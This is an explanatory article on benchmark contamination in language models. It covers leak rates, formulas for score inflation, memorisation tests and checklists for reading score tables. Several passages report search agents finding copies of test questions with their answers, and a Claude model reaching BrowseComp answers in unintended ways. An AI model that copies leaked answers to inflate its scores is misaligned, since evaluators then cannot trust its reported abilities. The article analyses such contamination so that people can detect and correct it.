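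*ConStat* objects that GSM1k came without a statistical test for contamination and that small differences between the two sets of problems could explain part of the fall in scores. Its own GSM8K results correct for difficulty and still show Mistral 7B's score inflated by about 8 points. Reasoning scores were evidently inflated for some models in early 2024.

GSM1k is now mainly of historical interest, because problems at this level are too easy for recent models. Llama 3 70B's chat version had already reached 90% on GSM8K in 2024. Newer tests regularly introduce new problems. LiveBench adds questions every month, some from recent mathematics competitions, and the AIME provides a new set each year. This leaves less time for questions to leak, but a new set may be harder or easier than the last, so a change in score between sets is weak evidence of contamination.

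### Why a fall does not prove contamination

Even a trivial rewording can change a score. In *Confounders in Instance Variation for the Analysis of Data Contamination*, Mehrbakhsh, Garigliotti and colleagues (2024) tested Llama 2 7B on 1,000 addition problems in seven wordings. Before they deliberately leaked any of the problems to the model, it did best with "Find the sum of" and worst with "Perform an addition operation on the numerical values".

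They then fine-tuned the model on 700 of the number pairs. For numbers of some lengths, the model scored higher on new pairs in an easy wording than on leaked pairs in a harder one. A researcher who compared only those two results would conclude that the leak had not raised the model's score. If the leaked pairs had the easy wording and the new pairs had the harder one, the comparison would exaggerate the leak's effect.

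Scores can also stay high after rewording because the model can still use what it memorised. Sun, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *The Emperor's New Clothes in Benchmarking?*, tested 20 ways of changing questions on ten models and five benchmarks. They first used three detection methods to exclude models that seemed to have seen the tests, and then fine-tuned the rest on the test questions. They judged each change by two measures:

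- Fidelity is the share of questions on which a clean model gets the same result, right or wrong, before and after the change.
- Resistance is the share of changed questions on which the model gets the same result before and after training on the original test.

Comparing results question by question matters because errors can cancel out in the total. When Sun and colleagues rewrote MMLU using Zhu and colleagues' method, clean models got a different result on about 16% of the questions. An almost unchanged average, like Llama 2's, may therefore still mean that many questions became easier or harder.

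The next table shows the percentage of questions on which contamination changed the result (100% minus resistance). In this version of the experiment, the researchers mixed the test questions with 20,000 other examples and trained on the mixture once.

| Benchmark | Original wording | With synonyms | With Zhu and colleagues' method |
|---|---|---|---|
| ARC | 7.7 | 7.6 | 6.3 |
| MMLU | 11.8 | 11.2 | 10.1 |
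| TruthfulQA | 20.6 | 20.6 | 17.1 |
| GSM8K | 25.2 | 25.2 | 23.2 |
| RepliQA | 29.1 | 22.7 | 19.9 |

On MMLU and GSM8K, replacing words with synonyms barely reduced the influence of the leak. None of the 16 methods that tried to preserve the questions' meaning was significantly better, on every benchmark where it could be used, than leaving the questions unchanged.

Four other methods used a language model to write new questions based on the old ones, and these reduced the effect of contamination much more. On MMLU, contamination changed the result on as few as 3% of the new questions. But clean models also got different results on at least 30% of the new questions than on the originals, because the new questions often tested something else. For example, one ARC question about the products of an acid-base reaction became a question about how that reaction compares with similar ones.

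RepliQA is the most relevant of these benchmarks to the idea that contamination inflates scores less on tests of specific facts. Contamination changed more results on RepliQA than on any of the others, including GSM8K. RepliQA's questions are about invented people and places, so an uncontaminated model should answer almost none of them correctly, and nearly all of the changed results were presumably gains. On MMLU, the models could already answer many of the questions, so contamination could raise their scores less.

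The ranking is only a rough guide to inflation because it counts changes in both directions, the benchmarks use different answer formats, and the leak came through fine-tuning. Still, the result is hard to reconcile with the claim that models inherently gain little from leaked questions about obscure facts.

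## Which benchmark scores can be trusted when contamination is suspected?

A score is safest to trust when few of the benchmark's questions have leaked, or when the model would have answered most of the leaked ones correctly anyway. The type of question, whether facts, common sense or reasoning, is a weaker guide, because a benchmark whose score rises little per leaked question can still be more inflated than another if many more of its questions have leaked.

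### From single questions to the whole score

The average gain on a leaked question is retention multiplied by the model's room to improve. Questions that didn't leak gain nothing, unless there is carry-over, so for the whole benchmark

inflation = share of questions leaked × retention × (1 − accuracy without the leak).

Suppose 29% of a knowledge-dense benchmark has leaked, about the rate Li and colleagues found for MMLU. If retention is 0.05 and the model would score 70% without the leak, inflation is 0.29 × 0.05 × 0.30, or about 0.4 percentage points. Now suppose 1% of a common-sense benchmark has leaked, about the rate for WinoGrande. If retention is 0.3 and the model would again score 70% without the leak, inflation is 0.01 × 0.3 × 0.30, or about 0.1 percentage points. The knowledge score is inflated nearly five times as much, even though the gain per leaked question is only a sixth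 as large.

Which score is inflated more depends on the leak rates. If the common-sense benchmark leaked at 12.4%, HellaSwag's rate in the same study, its score would be 1.1 points too high, a larger error than the knowledge score's.

### How many questions have leaked

Infini-gram mini's contamination monitor counts a question as leaked if at least 80% of its 50-character stretches appear word for word in a body of web text. The table shows the rates of leaked questions for DCLM-baseline, a training set filtered from about a decade of web crawls, and the range across six Common Crawl releases from the first half of 2025.

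| Benchmark | DCLM-baseline, % leaked | 2025 crawls, % leaked |
|---|---|---|
| MMLU | 28.4 | 9.0–13.5 |
| GPQA | 0.0 | 0.7–2.7 |
| GSM8K | 0.4 | 0.7–74.2 |
| AIME 2024 | 0.0 | 3.3–40.0 |
| OpenBookQA | 15.6 | 12.2–30.2 |
| ARC, harder half | 34.1 | 3.1–11.9 |
| HellaSwag | 0.0 | 0.0–0.1 |
| WinoGrande | 0.0 | 0.0 |

The contamination rate for GSM8K was 74.2% in one crawl and 7.3% in the next, perhaps because the first crawl included a full copy of the test. Developers usually combine many crawls, so the highest rate is a better guide than the average to how much of a benchmark could be in a new model's training data.

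The monitor searches only for the questions, but *Infini-gram mini* used a language model to sort the matches and found that about 85% of those in DCLM-baseline included the answer. In a crawl from January 2025, 64% of matches included the answer and another 30% had the question without it.

In *Benchleaking Is Accelerating*, Qin, Xie and colleagues (2026) searched models' output for evidence of training on leaked questions. They gave a base model a few solved examples and a test question, then let it keep writing after it had answered, because base models tend to continue with more questions in the same format. They counted a test question as leaked if it was not in the prompt but the model wrote it out word for word, with all its options and the correct answer, ignoring differences in capitals and spacing.

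After answering a question, Baidu's ERNIE-5.5-Flash-Base often continued with the next questions in the test set, in order. In one case, it answered an OpenBookQA question and then wrote 15 more, 14 of which matched the test exactly. On HumanEval, it reproduced a typo, "examble". By this measure, 85.4% of OpenBookQA had leaked to the model, along with 80.1% of GSM8K, 34.6% of GPQA and 6.9% of MMLU. For DeepSeek-V4-Flash-Base, the rates were zero for OpenBookQA and GPQA, 0.8% for GSM8K and under 0.1% for MMLU.

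This method probably misses many leaks, because it works best when a model has trained on the benchmark file itself, with the questions in order. If the model trained on an MMLU question from a study site instead, the preceding question in the test doesn't make it particularly likely to write that one next. The method can also raise false alarms. It flagged 13–14% of WinoGrande for all four models tested, because WinoGrande consists of pairs of sentences that differ by one word, and a model given one can easily produce the other.

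### What the leaks did to one model's scores

Qin and colleagues limited the credit models get for leaks by recalculating their scores, marking an answer wrong whenever the question was detected as leaked. ERNIE's average over 20 benchmarks fell from 85.2% to 68.6%, which moved it from first to last among the four models. This correction overstates inflation, because the model would have answered many of those questions correctly without the leak.

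The same figures give a fairer estimate, which is the model's accuracy on the questions that the method did not flag. ERNIE's corrected score on OpenBookQA was 14.2%, and those correct answers all came from the 14.6% of questions that were unflagged, so the model got about 97% of the unflagged questions right. The table applies this calculation to four benchmarks. The gain is the estimated performance gain, with the unflagged questions as the clean subset.

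| Benchmark | % leaked | Score, % | Unflagged questions, % correct | Gain, in points | Implied retention |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenBookQA | 85.4 | 98.6 | 97.3 | 1.3 | too few unflagged questions |
| GSM8K | 80.1 | 91.2 | 86.5 | 4.7 | 0.4 |
| GPQA | 34.6 | 59.2 | 50.2 | 9.0 | 0.5 |
| MMLU | 6.9 | 86.9 | 86.5 | 0.4 | 0.4 |

Retention is about the same for a test of academic knowledge, one of arithmetic reasoning and one that mixes the two. But the gain on GPQA is more than 20 times the gain on MMLU, almost entirely because more of GPQA leaked and the model had more room to improve on it. OpenBookQA had the highest leak rate, but the model's score on it rose little because the model could already answer nearly all of its questions.

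These estimates assume that the unflagged questions were as hard as the flagged ones and had not leaked. This looks reasonable for GPQA, because the other three models, in which the method detected no GPQA leaks, scored between 47.5% and 50.9%, close to ERNIE's 50.2% on the unflagged questions. The GSM8K figure is less certain because it is based on only about 260 unflagged questions. The table also can't show whether facts are harder to memorise, because the method detects a question only if the model has memorised it thoroughly.

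### Why estimates for HellaSwag disagree

Published leak rates for HellaSwag run from 0% to about 12% under fairly strict definitions, and one looser method gives 85%.

| Source | What counts as a leak | % leaked |
|---|---|---|
| Infini-gram mini | at least 80% of the scene's 50-character stretches appear word for word | 0.0–0.1 |
| Qin and colleagues | the model writes out the scene, all four endings and the answer | 0.0 |
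| Qin and colleagues | the model writes out the scene | 2.0–3.4 |
| *Llama 2* | long matching sequences cover at least 80% of the tokens | 8.4 |
| Li and colleagues | a web page contains most of the words of the scene and correct ending | 12.4 |
| *The Llama 3 Herd of Models* | eight-token matches cover more than a chosen share of the tokens | 85 |

HellaSwag may be contaminated despite the zeros. Its wrong endings are not on WikiHow, so a model could memorise a WikiHow passage, including the real continuation, and still be unable to write out all four options. The monitor could also miss a match, because it searches for exact strings of characters and the formatting of the WikiHow page and the benchmark might differ slightly.

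The 85% figure has the opposite problem, because short phrases can match by coincidence. Using their low thresholds, Singh and colleagues likewise flagged more than half of the questions on average for eight of their 13 benchmarks in Llama 1's training data. A leak rate is therefore hard to interpret without knowing how leaks were defined. The most useful rate for the inflation formula is the share of questions that appeared with their answers in text the model actually trained on.

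### Does a memorised fact count as knowledge?

A correct answer to a leaked factual question still measures knowledge in one sense, because the model now knows the fact. But the leaked questions no longer represent the wider field that the test is meant to sample.

Suppose a field consists of 100,000 facts and a model knows 60% of them. On a test of 1,000 facts chosen at random, the model should score about 60%. If 300 of the questions leak and the model learns the 120 or so answers it was missing, its score rises to about 72%, while its knowledge of the field rises to only about 60.12%.

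Testers can check for this by writing two more sets of questions. The first set tests the leaked facts in another form. Instead of asking how many chromosomes a body cell contains, they might describe a skin cell with 47 and ask whether that is one too many, one too few or normal. The second set covers facts that did not leak but are about equally rare in ordinary text, with the same topic and answer format. Testers can roughly estimate rarity by counting the documents that mention both the subject of a question and its answer, as Kandpal and colleagues did.

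A model that does well on the original questions but badly on the first new set has probably memorised the wording without being able to use the facts. If it does well on both but worse on the equally rare facts, it has learned the leaked facts, but its score on the original questions overstates what it knows about the field. Its accuracy on the equally rare facts is the better estimate.

*JudgeAgent* (2025) reports an experiment close to the first check. After researchers fine-tuned models on test questions, accuracy rose much more on those questions than on follow-up questions that extended them. Related questions can therefore expose a leak, but the result does not show whether the models had learned the facts, since a follow-up question may require a fact that the original did not.

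Even an uncontaminated score may not measure the ability the benchmark is meant to test. Chizhov and colleagues conclude that a high score on HellaSwag does not necessarily indicate common-sense reasoning, because most predictions on it do not depend on the question text. They think HellaSwag may still be useful to engineers as a rough signal.

### When the model can search the web

A model that can search the web during a test can find a leaked answer and copy it without having memorized it. The main reason to expect leaked factual questions to raise scores less is that models retain them weakly, and that reason doesn't apply when the model can search. Looking up a fact in an ordinary source is a legitimate use of search, but finding a copy of the test with its answers is search-time contamination.

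*Search-Time Data Contamination* (Han, Mankikar and colleagues, 2025) measured how often three of Perplexity's search agents retrieved a copy of the benchmark from Hugging Face, a site that hosts datasets. The agents did this for about 3.4% of the questions in Humanity's Last Exam (HLE), a set of 2,500 difficult questions written by experts. They did it for 1.0–1.2% of the questions in SimpleQA, which asks short factual questions, and 1.9–4.2% of those in GPQA.

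On HLE, the agents were right more often when they had found such a copy. Those questions might have been easier, so the researchers reran them with Hugging Face blocked, and accuracy fell by about 15%. If this means percentage points, copies on that site added about 0.5 points to the HLE score (15 × 0.034). Blocking the site also revealed an effect on GPQA for one agent that had not appeared when contaminated questions were compared with clean ones.

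Agents from Anthropic, Google and OpenAI almost never retrieved a Hugging Face page in these tests, but answers are available elsewhere. *Search-Time Contamination in Deep Research Agents* (Wang, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) examined every page that Alibaba's Tongyi Deep Research visited while answering medical questions. The agent visited a page with both the question and the answer for 24% of the questions in MedMCQA, an older exam-based benchmark, and for 8% of those from MMLU's medical subjects. On four other benchmarks, the rate was between 1% and 3%.

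The agent got about 95% of the MedMCQA questions right when it had found the answer and 85% when it had not. If the two groups of questions were equally hard, the leaks raised its overall score by about 2.4 points. The study provides little evidence on whether search helps more with facts than with reasoning, because the researchers removed the shortest half of the MMLU and MedMCQA questions, which they considered more likely to require only factual recall.

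Wang and colleagues report the largest inflation, 4%, on 149 questions from HLE. This appears to be the difference between the agent's overall score of 24.8% and its score of 20.8% on questions where no search result pointed to a site likely to host test material. But they detected a page containing the answer for only three of the 149 questions, and copying three answers can add at most 2 points to the score.

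A high leak rate doesn't necessarily inflate a score much. Google's Gemini Deep Research visited pages containing both the question and its answer for 60 of 100 questions from MedQA, a medical licensing test. It scored 99% with search and 97% without, so legitimate searching and leaked answers together added only 2 points.

Anthropic used reruns to correct a score in its report on Claude Opus 4.6 for BrowseComp, a test that asks for information that is hard to find online. After an improved check flagged 11 more cases in which a multi-agent version of the model had reached an answer in an unintended way, Anthropic blocked the leaks and ran those questions again. The score fell from 86.81% to 86.57%. Eight of the 11 answers were still correct, so marking them all wrong would have overstated the inflation.

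### Saturated, private and new tests

MMLU no longer separates strong models well. The four base models that Qin and colleagues tested in 2026 scored between 81.1% and 86.9%, while Meta's Llama 3 405B had already reached 85.2% in 2024. On HellaSwag, the same four models scored between 94.2% and 97.5%. High scores leave little room for inflation, but the differences between models are so small that even slight inflation can change the ranking.

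Akhtar, Reuel and colleagues (2026), in *When AI Benchmarks Plateau*, call a benchmark saturated when the best models are near the highest score yet reached and too close together to tell apart reliably. They measure this with

saturation index = exp(−R²),

where R is the difference between the best and fifth-best scores, divided by its standard error. An index near 1 means that the difference is small compared with the uncertainty. By this measure, 29 of the 60 benchmarks they studied were highly saturated, and older benchmarks tended to be more so.

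The index uses the square root of the number of questions, a deliberately cautious choice for large tests, so MMLU's 14,042 questions count as about 118. If the top five models scored between 85% and 87%, the index would be about 0.8, which is classed as high saturation. With the full number of questions, that 2-point difference would be nearly five standard errors, far more than chance would normally produce, though it could still come from leaks.

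Private test sets make leaks much less likely because the questions are not on the web. However, outsiders may have to trust one organisation's judgement that the questions are sound, as *Language model developers should report train-test overlap* (Zhang, Klyman and colleagues, 2025) points out. Testing a closed model also means sending the questions to its developer, who could store them and train on them later. Akhtar and colleagues found that private benchmarks were as saturated as public ones, but they had only four private benchmarks to compare. This result doesn't show that private sets fail to prevent contamination, since models can also saturate a test by getting better at the task.

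New questions work well for testing reasoning, because a new problem can test the same skill as an old one. Zhang and colleagues cite an outside tester who found that GPT-4 solved all ten of the pre-2021 Codeforces programming problems he tried, but none of the more recent ones. The newer problems may have been harder, but that can't easily explain a fall from 100% to zero.

New facts are less useful for measuring a model's stored knowledge, because a model cannot have learned facts that became public after its training ended. *EvoBrowseComp* (2026) uses such facts to test search agents, and regenerates its questions as they become overexposed. Even leading models answered fewer than 11% of the questions without web tools and fewer than 50% with them, which makes it a good test of searching. Older search tests can fail because models have since learned the answers. The Decoder's *AI search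 agents often confirm what they already know* describes tests in which MiniMax M2.5 solved 44.5% of BrowseComp from memory alone. *LiveBrowseComp* (2026), from the same researchers who ran those tests, uses time-bound questions to avoid this problem. Measuring stored knowledge instead requires unpublished questions about facts that have been public for years.

### What to ask about a table of scores

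- What share of the questions leaked, and how did the developer count them? Many developers do not say. When Zhang and colleagues reviewed the flagship models of 30 developers in 2024, only nine came with open training data or usable figures on overlap with the tests.

- Could leaks account for the whole difference between two models? Suppose one scores 86% on a test with 28% of its questions leaked. At worst, it got every leaked question right, which leaves 58 correct answers among the other 72 in every hundred, or 80.6%. If the leaked questions were no easier than the rest and there was no carry-over, the leaks added at most 5.4 points. They could explain a 2-point lead over a clean model but not a 10-point lead.

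- What did the model score on the clean questions, and how many were there? ERNIE's 97% on unflagged OpenBookQA questions comes from only 73 questions, so a few different answers would change it noticeably.

- Could the model search the web? If so, the developer should say which sites it blocked and whether anyone checked the pages the model visited. A score without search helps to show how much could have come from copied answers.

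- Does the ranking hold on a private or newer test of the same ability? The answer format should be similar, since practice with multiple-choice questions can raise a score without any leak.
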